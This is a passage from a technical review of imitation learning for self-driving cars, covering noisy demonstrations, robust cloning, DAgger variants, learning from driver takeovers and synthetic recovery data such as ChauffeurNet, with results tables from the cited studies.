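Bedi's explanation is that cloning averages over its demonstrations. Shaking goes in all directions and cancels out, but a wrong action that always occurs in the same part of the task doesn't. In driving, the tremor is like wandering within the lane, and the early release is like habitually rolling through stop signs. By this analogy, the outlier detector would catch the wandering, which does less harm, but miss the rolling stops. Two other filters that look only at the actions did even worse in the first test, ranking nearly all the damaged demonstrations above the clean ones.

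The test used only three training runs, a simple simulator and artificial faults. It also did not cover the harder part of the problem, which is keeping rare but correct demonstrations. One program produced all the good demonstrations, so the dataset contained no rare but correct ones for a filter to remove by mistake. The nearest-neighbour filter did best because it removes demonstrations that resemble few others, but this means it could also remove a correct swerve around a ladder.

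*CUPID* (2025), another robotics study, reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, correct the demonstrations rather than discard them. They move points on the human path that lie within a set distance of the lane's centreline to the nearest point on the centreline, and leave points further away unchanged. Combined with training to choose the right lane and keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users, this gave a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive, well above the same network trained by imitation alone. The replacement removes small drifts caused by distraction, but it also removes small deliberate movements, such as steering around a pothole, and it leaves large errors uncorrected.

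### Robust cloning

Robust estimation changes the loss so that a minority of bad pairs can't dominate it. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pairs may be wrong in any way, with $\epsilon$ below one half. Its method splits the data at random into batches of at most $1/(3\epsilon)$ pairs, so at most a third of the batches can contain a bad pair. It then computes the average loss in each batch and updates the network only on the batch with the median loss. The full version uses the same principle to compare two competing policies.

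They prove that the policy's error depends on the amount of data in the same way as when cloning clean demonstrations, plus a term that grows with $\epsilon$ and with how far training stops from the best solution. In four simulated walking and running tasks with 60,000 pairs, they replaced up to 20 per cent of the actions, in one version with the most extreme values possible. Ordinary cloning failed badly, while the robust method came close to cloning on clean data.

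Training only on the batch with the median loss removes the appropriate swerve as reliably as the slip. If the 100 situations are split into five batches of 20, only one batch contains the swerve. Its loss is high as long as the policy drives straight, so it is never the median batch and the network never trains on it. This happens even if the ladder is visible, because the network would have to learn the connection between ladder and swerve from a batch that is excluded until it has already learned it.

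Down-weighting has a similar flaw, which Liu, Tang and colleagues point out in an earlier method. The method retrains the policy repeatedly, weighting each pair by the probability that the previous policy gave to its action. In the example, the swerve's probability starts at 1 per cent and falls to 0.01 per cent after one round of retraining and 0.0001 per cent after two. An informative example loses its influence just as a corrupted one does if the policy gives its action a low probability.

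### Telling a swerve from a slip

Suppose a company has a million clips, of which 300 show appropriate emergency manoeuvres and 1,000 show slips and sensor faults that look equally extreme. A filter that discards the 1,000 most unusual clips will remove about 770 of the faults and 230 of the manoeuvres. Removing the faults gains little, because they go in all directions and would largely have cancelled out, but losing three quarters of the manoeuvres is more serious. If emergency manoeuvres behave like the lane changes that Zheng and colleagues studied, the path error in emergencies would rise by 30 to 50 per cent. The filter would also keep the clips of drivers rolling through stop signs, because there are too many of them to look unusual.

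A stricter frequency threshold removes more slips but also more correct rare actions, and a looser one does the reverse. Avoiding this trade-off requires information beyond how common an action is, and the easiest to get is the scene. Drivers tend to swerve when they meet a ladder in the road, while slips aren't tied to any particular kind of scene. An engineer can therefore search the recordings for ladders and keep what most drivers did there. This doesn't work for an event that the fleet recorded only once.

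The outcomes of a policy's own attempts can also help identify which demonstrations to discard. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) let a cloned robot attempt its task, trained a classifier to separate its successes from its failures, and discarded the demonstrations that resembled the failures. The retrained robot's success rate was 15 to 35 percentage points higher. For a car, this requires a simulator in which the policy can safely fail. The method may also discard good demonstrations, since a policy that has seen a swerve only once will probably swerve badly. Chen and colleagues name under-represented strategies as one cause of failure.

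The recording can sometimes show that a swerve was appropriate because the car would have hit an object if it had gone straight. This check depends on the car detecting the object, and a ladder lying flat or a flock of birds is hard to detect.

People can judge such clips, as the Waymo raters did. The effort depends mostly on how many clips a machine can rule out first. Waymo's search reduced 6.4 million miles to 6,888 miles, or about 230 hours of footage at 30 miles an hour, which a company could feasibly watch once. Grading alternative paths takes longer, and Xu and colleagues released grades only for the 479 validation clips, so each of the 2,037 training clips still shows a single driver's ungraded response.

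## What do corrections do with rare actions and bad labels?

Rare actions are easier to find and to tell from mistakes in corrections than in recordings of ordinary driving. An expert corrects the policy when it is about to do something the expert wouldn't do, so most corrections come from situations that the policy handles badly. Each correction also includes the action that the expert rejected.

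### Why corrections collect rare situations

Rare actions can make up a much larger share of corrections than of ordinary recordings. Suppose a fleet meets a ladder in the lane once in 1,000 hours, and steering around it takes four seconds. At ten pairs a second, the recordings hold 36 million pairs, and 40 of them show the swerve, or about one in 900,000. Now suppose a trained policy drives the same 1,000 hours, and the supervising drivers take over for four seconds once an hour. Their corrections add up to 40,000 pairs. If the policy fails to avoid the ladder, 40 of these pairs show the swerve, or one in 1,000, without anyone having to search the recordings for ladders. Once the policy can avoid ladders, drivers stop taking over for them, and the corrections come from its remaining mistakes.

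Logs from real cars show this concentration. Of the takeovers Ren and colleagues collected from production cars, 35.8 per cent concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, 33.5 per cent lane changes and 22.3 per cent obstacle avoidance. They also assembled a set of urban driving without takeovers, nearly half of which was lane keeping.

### Choosing which corrections to keep

Ordinary DAgger loses much of this advantage, because it adds the uneventful steps to the dataset too. Prakash, Behl and colleagues measured this effect in CARLA in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020), using Codevilla's network and the dense-traffic trips of the NoCrash test. The network first learned to imitate ten hours of an expert program's driving. In each round, it then drove for about 15 hours in the training town while the expert program labelled the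 situations it encountered.

The team made two changes to DAgger. First, it kept only the *critical* frames, where the network's braking differed most from the expert's. A fixed threshold selected about two hours of frames in the first round and fewer as the network improved. Second, the team used a *replay buffer* to hold the training set at ten hours, replacing random frames of the original expert driving with new critical ones. The table gives the percentage of trips completed after each round.

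| Method | Training conditions, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | New weather, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46 / 46 / 36 | 41 / 39 / 38 |
| Critical frames only | 47 / 50 / 57 | 25 / 47 / 27 |
| Critical frames and replay buffer | 47 / 60 / 58 | 26 / 47 / 54 |
| The same, starting from disturbed demonstrations | 47 / 63 / 63 | 31 / 48 / 60 |

Plain DAgger got worse even in the conditions it trained on. Prakash and colleagues explain that each round added mostly straight driving, so the dataset grew much faster than its variety. Sampling critical frames fixed this in the training conditions, but the network overfitted to those conditions until the replay buffer limited the dataset's size. Demonstrations of the expert recovering from small pushes to the steering helped further because they cover sideways drift, while the critical frames cover late braking.

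The team compared several rules for selecting frames, starting each time from a network that completed 18 per cent of trips in a new town. Choosing frames by braking error raised this to 33 per cent, as did choosing frames from junctions and turns. Choosing frames where the network's own output was most uncertain raised it only to 23 per cent. Kelly and colleagues had found uncertainty useful for locating unsafe situations, but they set their threshold from a human driver's takeovers. The team also tried the frames from the expert's driving on which the network made the largest errors. These worked as well as frames from the network's own drives in the training conditions, but gave only 23 per cent in the new town. This suggests that hard situations the policy reaches by itself are more useful than those in the expert's recordings.

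In the new town with new weather, the improved network completed 25 per cent of trips, compared with 26 per cent for cloning. It collided far less often but ran out of time more often, partly because it stopped at red lights and partly because other cars blocked the road. The cloned network was probably an unusually good one. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the average completion rate rose from 14.6 per cent after cloning to 27.0 after three rounds, and the standard deviation fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. With plain DAgger, the average reached only 17.8 and the standard deviation was 3.6. Training on more of the decisive frames probably made the results depend less on the random seed.

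### The weight of a single correction

The expert program in these experiments made few labelling mistakes. People make more, and a mistake among corrections has a large effect because, as with a rare swerve, there are few other examples to outweigh it. With squared error, one 30-degree slip among 99 straight drives moved the policy's output by 0.3 degrees. If the slip happens during a takeover and counts 15 times, as takeover frames did in the best mixture of Gao and colleagues, the output moves by 3.9 degrees.

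A neural network can at least confine some of the damage to similar scenes. A car that scores paths with a few weights can't, because every takeover changes the weights that it uses everywhere. Suppose the weights on clearance and smoothness are both 0.8, and the car is passing a row of parked cars. Staying on its line gives a clearance of 0.9 metres and a smoothness of −0.2, for a score of 0.56. Swinging out gives 1.5 metres and −1.0, for a score of 0.40, so the car stays on its line. Then the driver sneezes and pulls the wheel, and the car swings out. With a step size of 0.5, the update changes the weights to

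$$(0.8,\ 0.8)+0.5\cdot(0.6,\ -0.8)=(1.1,\ 0.4).$$

Swinging out now scores 1.25 and staying on the line scores 0.91, so the car swerves around every row of parked cars it meets. It also accepts harsher lane changes, because the weight on smoothness has halved. Both changes come from a single correction caused by a sneeze.

### Learning less from corrections that no objective explains

The cautious update rule of Bobu and colleagues limits this damage, because it takes a smaller step when the robot's features explain a correction poorly. Its confidence in a correction is

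$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the person's push on the robot arm, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push with the same effect on the features, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is how much people dislike effort. If the person pushes with strength 2 when 1.9 would have had the same effect, the difference of squares in the denominator is 0.39. If 0.5 would have been enough, the difference is 3.75, and the confidence $\hat\beta$ is about a tenth as high.

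The team told twelve people what to correct, so it knew which of their corrections concerned a feature that the robot had. It used these corrections to turn $\hat\beta$ into the probability that a known feature explains a correction. If that probability is 0.2 for the sneeze, the weights change only to (0.86, 0.72). Staying on the line then scores 0.63 and swinging out scores 0.57, so the car stays on the line.

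Another twelve people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the problem, its movement ended up significantly closer to the intended one with the cautious rule than with the ordinary rule. The two rules did about equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule.

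In a real car, the system might still mistake a swerve caused by a sneeze for a deliberate correction. A steering wheel turns only left or right, so an accidental swerve can change the clearance about as directly as a deliberate one, and the estimate would then treat it as a preference for more room. Overlapping features can also mislead the system. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, some of the movements also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The researchers expect this to become more common with richer sets of objectives, since a very flexible set can explain almost any single correction.

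The opposite error is to discard good corrections. A car with no feature for objects lying on the road can't explain why its driver swerved around a ladder, so it learns little from the swerve. Filters that remove unusual demonstrations cause the same loss, but here the car discards the correction because it can't represent the driver's reason. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could ask for clarification instead of ignoring the correction.

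When a robot can't explain a correction, what it should ask for depends on why. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a missing feature from one that the robot learned too narrowly. The robot in the study had learned to carry coffee around a laptop, but only with the laptop in one place. When the laptop moved and a person pushed the arm away from it, no feature explained the push. The robot then checked whether any feature would have explained the same push at the laptop's old position. The laptop feature would have, so the robot moved that feature to the new position. If none had, the robot would have asked for demonstrations of a new feature. A car that has learned to leave room for cyclists only on its right could use the same check when its driver steers away from a cyclist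 on the left. The method was tested in a small simulation, and it assumes that each correction concerns one feature and that the robot knows which object has moved.

### Late and needless takeovers

A deliberate takeover can also be a poor example. Some drivers take over when the car has done nothing wrong, and others step in later than they should.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds of the clips show factory driver-assistance systems, so the study is better evidence of how people take over than of how learned policies fail. Wang and Zhou removed clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign that the system couldn't handle, and clips whose context was unclear. This left 6,206 clips, or 38 per cent. A training set that treated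 all the takeovers as signs of bad driving would include many in which the driver just wanted to go a different way.

In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

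This doesn't prove that the drivers reacted slowly, because even prompt braking takes time to work. With a gap of $s$ metres and a closing speed of $c$ metres per second, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle in front by more than $c^2/s$. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, that is 1.25 metres per second squared. Whatever caused the delay, a policy that copies the recording learns to let the gap shrink just as far.

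The recording may also lack the reason for the takeover. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed a vehicle that the car's recorded signals missed, registered late or described inconsistently. If a policy were trained on those signals, its training data would show the driver braking hard for no apparent reason.

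### Learning from 11,162 imperfect takeovers

Late and needless takeovers both give a policy bad targets to learn from. The policy that Ren and colleagues retrained plans six seconds ahead, so its target at any moment is the path the car drove over the next six seconds. If a late takeover comes three seconds into that path, the target is three seconds of the policy's own bad driving followed by the driver's correction. Imitating it teaches the policy to keep driving badly and then swerve. If the takeover was needless, imitation teaches the policy to abandon a good plan.

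Gao and colleagues avoided copying any action from the second before a takeover. Ren and colleagues instead looked for a better target, and their method doesn't need anyone to sort takeovers into late, needless and well-timed ones.

They first build a list of candidate paths for each moment. Five candidates are earlier versions of the driver's correction:

$$\tau_{t,j}=\big\{\,p_t(k\delta+\Delta_j)-p_t(\Delta_j)\,\big\}_{k=1}^{60}$$

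Here $p_t(s)$ is the car's position $s$ seconds after the moment $t$, $\delta$ is 0.1 seconds, and the shift $\Delta_j$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The formula takes the path the car drove starting $\Delta_j$ seconds later and moves its start to the car's current position. With a shift of two seconds, a correction that began after three seconds begins after one. If a shifted path's initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres a second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, the team replaces it with a slightly altered copy of the recorded path.

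Some shifted corrections would still leave the road, for example on a curved ramp. The candidate list therefore also includes the deployed policy's 32 plans, three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each, and the recorded path. If the takeover was needless, one of the policy's plans may be the best candidate.

A second network, the *trajectory scorer*, then gives each candidate a score based on the scene. It trains with two losses. One rewards it for giving a high score to the candidate closest to the recorded path, with only a tenth of the usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. The other applies only in those six seconds and lowers the score of the recorded path:

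$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UP}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{\,s(\tau^*)-\tilde s}\big)$$

$s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 1.0 and the alternatives 0.2, the loss is 1.17. If the recorded path's score drops to −1.0, the loss falls to 0.26. Training on this loss therefore lowers the score of the path that led to a takeover relative to the typical alternative, but it doesn't show which alternative is best, because the car never drove any of them.

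Finally, the team retrains the policy's planning layers on the recorded paths, replacing some of them with the best candidate path. It does this only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the candidate scores at least about 0.1 more than the recorded path. This changed about a third of the training targets in that window.

The table breaks down the success rates on the 587 rebuilt scenes by type of scenario, in per cent.

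| Scenario | Scenes | Deployed policy | Direct imitation | Selective replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All | 587 | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

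Direct imitation helped most in left turns and when meeting oncoming traffic, so even imperfect takeovers contain useful information. It passed five fewer of the 245 cut-in scenes than the deployed policy and one fewer of the 49 obstacle scenes. Late corrections would explain this, since a cut-in leaves little time to react, but differences this small could be chance. The gain from selective replacement is better supported because it passed 37 more scenes than direct imitation and did better in every category. In one rebuilt scene, the deployed policy braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained policy braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

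Further tests show which parts of the method matter, on nearly the same set of scenes:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5% |
| No random versions of the policy's plans | 73.23% |
| Five random versions of each plan instead of three | 78.62% |
| One shifted correction instead of five | 75.25% |
| Three shifted corrections instead of five | 75.93% |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded paths | 77.16% |
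| Scorer trained to prefer the driver's recorded path to the policy's plan | 76.31% |
| Replacement whenever any candidate scores higher | 79.36% |

With earlier corrections but no random versions of the policy's plans, the method did no better than direct imitation. Liu and colleagues had raised their driving score by training a policy to prefer an expert program's action to its own. A similar preference applied to human takeovers treats the late path as the better one, and it gave the lowest success rate of the three ways of training the scorer.

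Replacing targets without restrictions changed 78 per cent of them and gave worse results than replacing a third. This is unsurprising because the scorer makes mistakes. On driving without takeovers, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the human's over six seconds, although the closest candidate was 0.33 metres away.

The checks that Ren and colleagues describe cover invalid plans and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. A policy that had learned from needless takeovers to brake or give way too often could pass them all. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method corrects lateness than that it stops the policy from learning excessive caution.

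### Does it matter who corrects?

The correcting driver's skill seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in a simulator. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experienced and inexperienced drivers use a keyboard to correct the same policy in CARLA, then trained a separate system on each group's corrections. The table shows driving scores averaged over three test runs.

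| Corrections | Long routes | Short routes | Very short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.96 | 50.41 | 52.08 |
| From inexperienced drivers | 34.50 | 62.82 | 71.07 |
| From experienced drivers | 35.61 | 64.04 | 72.59 |

Corrections from inexperienced drivers produced about nine tenths of the gain. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy's mistakes, such as turning the wrong way, were obvious enough for almost anyone to correct. Their system also triggered takeovers using a rule based on obstacles and distance from the route, which probably hid differences in how well drivers judged when to step in. On real roads, misjudging when to step in is one of the main sources of bad corrections.

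The number of corrections mattered more than who gave them. When Shi and colleagues limited human control to 1,500 frames, the driving score on long routes was 26.45, slightly below the score with no corrections. The system mixes the original policy's action with one from a model trained to imitate the human, according to the predicted probability that the human would take over. The researchers suspect that too few corrections made this prediction unreliable.

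Skill had a clearer effect in the earlier *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), where people guided a policy as it learned by trial and error. In sections where the human didn't intervene, policies guided by proficient participants had an average reward of −0.26, compared with −0.49 for the others (standard deviation 0.18 in each group). The researchers still concluded that their method didn't require proficient guides. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested people who had spent at least 20 hours in the MetaDrive simulator and people who had spent less than one. Its method, which combines human feedback with physics knowledge, outperformed an older one at both skill levels, and the improvement was larger for beginners. These results suggest that a good method can make up for some lack of skill, but they come from simulators,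 where a bad correction puts nobody at risk.

### How faulty actions enter the data and how to find them

| Data | How a faulty action gets in | What weakens its effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A slip, a bad habit or a sensor fault | Many similar recordings, unless the fault is a common habit | Other drivers' actions in similar scenes |
| Labels from a person not in control | Turning too far or reacting late | Little, because the errors go in the same direction | Labelling the same frames twice, or in slow motion |
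| The driving before a takeover | The policy's own mistake becomes a target | Lower weight or a replaced target | The time of the takeover in the log |
| The recovery | An accidental, needless or exaggerated takeover | Few similar corrections | A replay of the policy's rejected plan |
| Updates to the car's objective | The driver's reason isn't among the features | A smaller step when no feature explains the correction | Later corrections in the opposite direction |

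Faults before a takeover are the easiest to find, because the log shows where they are. Faults in the recovery are harder to find, but if the log includes the policy's rejected plan, engineers can compute what would have happened if the car had followed it. Demonstrations don't offer this comparison. If the plan would have hit a van and the driver's path avoided it, the takeover was justified. If both were safe, the driver probably had a different preference or took over needlessly. If the driver's path passed closer to the van than the plan, the driver may have made a mistake. The test fails when the car didn't detect the danger, as in the 97 cases that Wang and Zhou found. A filter that relied on the car's signals would reject the takeovers in which the driver saw something the car had missed.

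Schwager and colleagues propose repetition as another check. To keep accidental pedal presses out of the data, the system would learn only where the same driver intervenes consistently over several drives. This works for a bend that the car always takes too slowly, but it would discard a swerve around a ladder in the road, because the ladder is usually there only once.

Learning from corrections can also expose its own errors, because the retrained policy drives again. The car that learned to swing out after a sneeze will do so beside the next row of parked cars, where the driver can steer it back to its line. With the same step size, that single correction returns the weights to exactly (0.8, 0.8). A cloned policy with the same fault could keep it until someone tested the policy in closed loop. But the repair depends on the driver intervening, and many drivers would tolerate a car that gives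 parked cars 60 centimetres more room than necessary.

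## Can simulated corrections replace human ones?

Software can produce corrections without a driver intervening. It can shift the camera view, bend a recorded path or let the policy drive in a simulator, and then compute an action that brings the car back on course. This works well against drift. It is much less useful for teaching a car how it ought to behave, because the computed action always comes from a human recording or from rules that engineers wrote.

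### Shifted cameras and a noisy steering wheel

The side cameras that Bojarski and colleagues used are the simplest form of simulated correction. Each side view needs a new steering label, which can be calculated from geometry. Suppose the left camera sits $d=0.5$ metres from the middle of the car, so its image resembles what the driver would see from that far to the left. To rejoin the line $L$ metres ahead, the car has to follow an arc of curvature $2d/L^2$. At 5 metres a second, a two-second return covers 10 metres, and a car of ordinary length has to turn its front wheels about 1.6 degrees to the right. At 15 metres a second, the return covers 30 metres and needs only 0.18 degrees. The engineer adds this angle to the driver's steering angle to get the new label. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, trained the lane-following part of their system this way, and the finished network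 needed only the centre camera.

Side cameras show only small sideways offsets, not situations such as a car arriving too fast behind a lorry. Software can shift an image further using an estimate of each pixel's distance, but Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, list several faults in the results: the distances are noisy, the software has to fill in whatever was hidden from the original camera, and reflections at night come out wrong. They usually keep the shift below four metres. The faults also grow with the shift, so a network can learn to infer its displacement from them and steer back without using the road. To discourage this, they added noise that limits the output of the image-processing layers to about 700 bits of information.

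Another method disturbs the expert with noise during a demonstration, as in the analysis by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes DART, which automatically adjusts the noise to resemble the errors the finished policy is likely to make. If the network is likely to be half a degree off, the noise should be roughly that size.

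With noise injection, the expert feels the effect of each action, unlike a person labelling a DAgger run. People who taught a household robot to fetch an object from a cluttered shelf could work despite the noise, and the resulting policy was more robust than one trained by plain behavior cloning. In traffic, however, nudging the steering is still dangerous.

### ChauffeurNet

Researchers can alter a recorded path after the drive without endangering anyone. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) did this at Waymo with about 30 million examples of expert driving, or 60 days at the wheel. Its network received a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the surrounding vehicles, and produced a path. The network didn't have to interpret camera images, and the software could easily redraw the scene with the car in a different position. With plain cloning, however,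 the car would still get stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street, or hit it.

To create a recovery, the software keeps the start and end of a recorded path, moves the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth curve through the three points, and the second half of the curve leads the car back to the recorded path. Bansal and colleagues discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that hit another road user or left the road. They gave each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network wouldn't learn to drive as if it were always off course.

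The network should not copy a path that ends in a collision, so the team added losses that penalise any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or the area off the road. On ordinary recordings, a collision loss soon stops having any effect, because nobody crashes in them and a network that stays close to the driver's path has no overlap to penalise. The perturbed paths keep the loss active because some of them end in collisions. Finally, the team tried *imitation dropout*, which switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so that only the other losses guide the network on those examples.

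They tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario, so five percentage points in the table are a single run.

| Training | Parked car: passes / collides / gets stuck | Recovers from a displaced start | Slower car ahead: slows / collides / gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20 / 50 / 30% | 0% | 75 / 0 / 25% |
| With perturbed paths | 55 / 45 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
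| With perturbed paths and added losses | 40 / 60 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| The same, imitation loss halved | 55 / 45 / 0% | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| The same, imitation dropout instead | 90 / 10 / 0% | 100% | 85 / 5 / 10% |

Training on perturbed paths alone fixed half of the failures to recover. The added losses didn't help further until the team weakened the imitation loss, probably because the network had been trained as strongly to copy paths that hit things as to satisfy the new losses. The best version was slightly too aggressive. In two of the runs behind a slower car, it tried to squeeze past and grazed the left edge of the road.

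All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and lane following, so a test of only those tasks would have shown no difference between them. Plain cloning had a lower open-loop error than the best version on unperturbed recordings.

The team then let the best version plan the path of a real car, which handled stop signs and turns and stayed on course. They published videos of these runs but no failure rates. They thought the system was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and expected it to need trial and error in simulation to learn merging and other highly interactive manoeuvres.

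### When a synthetic recovery misleads

Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* that artificial recoveries in a small dataset can contaminate the driving style the network should learn, "acting as misguiding outliers". Giving perturbed examples a tenth of the weight partly addresses this objection.

Suppose a driver usually keeps to the middle of the lane but often moves 20 centimetres to the left to stay clear of lorries. If the software displaces a mid-lane recording 20 centimetres to the left, it labels a position this driver often chose as a mistake. If the training data contain 90 real examples of holding the wheel straight there and 10 synthetic ones that steer one degree to the right, all with indistinguishable inputs, a network trained with squared error will steer 0.1 degrees to the right,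 steadily pulling the car away from the driver's line. If each synthetic example gets a tenth of the weight of a real one, the pull falls to about 0.01 degrees. Synthetic recoveries that start a metre off the line don't cause this problem, because no real examples contradict them.

Acerbo and colleagues had only about half an hour of one person's driving data, so they left out synthetic recoveries and put the lane limits into the loss. Their network outputs a few control points that define a smooth curve, and the curve can't leave the polygon that the points form. The loss rises steeply when a point crosses a lane boundary or reaches the vehicle in front. In a simulated replica of a recorded drive, the cloned policy drifted out of its lane after a few seconds, while the constrained one stayed in. The constrained policy still broke the safety limits in some artificial car-following runs where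 the car ahead was slow and the time to collision was short from the start. The penalties also only keep the car out of certain places, so the policy doesn't learn from them how this driver would return from the edge of the lane.

In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to random disturbances. The disturbances are chosen without regard to the policy, so training probably includes too many situations that the policy would never reach and too few that it would. They cite two earlier traffic models in which this kind of noise brought little or no improvement on the main test. Letting the policy drive during training addresses the problem directly, because the situations then come from its own actions.

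### Letting a program label the learner's drives

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, replaced DAgger's expert with a path planner. They used recordings of real traffic at roundabouts, junctions and merges. The policy controls one of the recorded vehicles, and the others follow their recorded tracks whatever it does. The software therefore knows where every other vehicle will be, and a search algorithm can look for the cheapest safe path from wherever the learner has ended up. Each step of a candidate path costs

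$$w_1a^2+w_2\,\kappa v^2+w_3(v-v_g)^2+\text{Col},$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $\kappa$ the curvature of the route, $v$ the speed and $v_g$ the desired speed. The last term is infinite if the car would collide and zero otherwise. The weights $w$ set the balance between comfort and progress.

A round of driving produced more than 500,000 frames, and planning for all of them would have taken weeks, so Yin and colleagues ran the planner only for frames shortly before a crash, or at the moment a second network rated the driving least like a human's. The two rules worked about equally well. Across seven locations, cloning succeeded in 39 to 77 per cent of held-out cases, and the policy trained on pre-crash frames in 82 to 92 per cent. The gains slowed after the fifth of ten rounds, and performance slipped slightly at some locations. The team suspects that the added data distorted the original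 data mix, much as Prakash and colleagues found with plain DAgger.

The planner's foresight is also a weakness. The planner may send the car into a roundabout because an approaching vehicle is about to leave, but the learner has no access to that information.

*ADAPS* generates corrections from simulated crashes. The policy drives in a three-dimensional simulator until it crashes, and a second simulator replays the crash in two dimensions. A collision-avoidance program finds the first moment at which it detects the danger and the last at which it can still prevent the crash, then plans a safe path from every recorded moment in between. One collision with an obstacle on a straight road yielded 74 safe paths and about 34,500 training images.

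Before training on that accident, the policy hit the obstacle in every run. Afterward, it avoided the obstacle in all 50 test runs. On a curved road it still hit the obstacle every time until the team simulated and solved a crash there too, so training on one accident did little to prepare it for a slightly different one. The policy's design also mattered. It has a separate module that detects danger and hands control to another module trained for avoidance. A single network without such a module, trained on the same accidents, never learned to avoid the obstacle.

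Li and colleagues claim that their method needs fewer rounds than DAgger because one accident produces up to 212 times as many images as one safe drive. They treat one safe drive as a round of DAgger. The multiple was 98 on the curved road and 178 on open ground. In their bound, the error due to chance depends on the number of rounds times the number of paths per round, and this product has to be of the order of $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a drive. For a drive of 600 steps, 74 paths per round would cut the rounds from 360,000 to about 4,900, ignoring constants. However, the bound treats the paths as independent drives, and 74 paths out of the same crash are not independent. The team didn't count how many rounds DAgger would have needed on the same roads.

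### Steering back to the recording

A recording can serve as the expert if the learner stays near it. Zhang and colleagues apply this principle in CAT-K (closest among top-K), a method for policies that choose from a list of short movements. The policy first learns by cloning and then drives through the recorded scenes. At each step, the software carries out whichever of the policy's $K$ most probable movements ends nearest to the recorded position. The training label is the movement from the whole list that would bring the car closest to the next recorded position.

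Suppose the recorded driver turned left at a junction, and the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to going straight, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right. If the car followed the policy, it would often go straight, and a label that pulled it back towards the left turn would make no sense. With $K=2$, the car turns left, a little off the recorded line, and the label brings it back. If $K$ equals the number of possible actions, the method is the same as plain cloning.

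After this fine-tuning, a traffic model with 7 million parameters scored higher for realism on a public Waymo benchmark than a model of the same family with 102 million. In a policy that plans one car's path, the fine-tuning cut collisions by 25.7 per cent and off-road driving by 33.9 per cent. It needs no reward, planner or new human data. But the recorded action has to be among the policy's likely choices, and a swerve around a ladder that the policy gives a probability of 1 per cent may not be. The method therefore helps least with the rare actions that cloning has already missed.

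Goff and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops openpilot, get their labels from a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the car's next position. Theirs also receives one second of the recording from a few seconds later and predicts a path that ends there. When the policy has strayed, this path leads back to where the human driver went. The policy learns to produce the same actions without the future recording.

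The team trained three policies and tested them in MetaDrive. One learned by cloning. The other two learned from their own driving in simulation, one with shifted images and the other with images from the world model, which was trained on about 6,700 hours of video.

| Training | Settles in its lane | Completes a lane change | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
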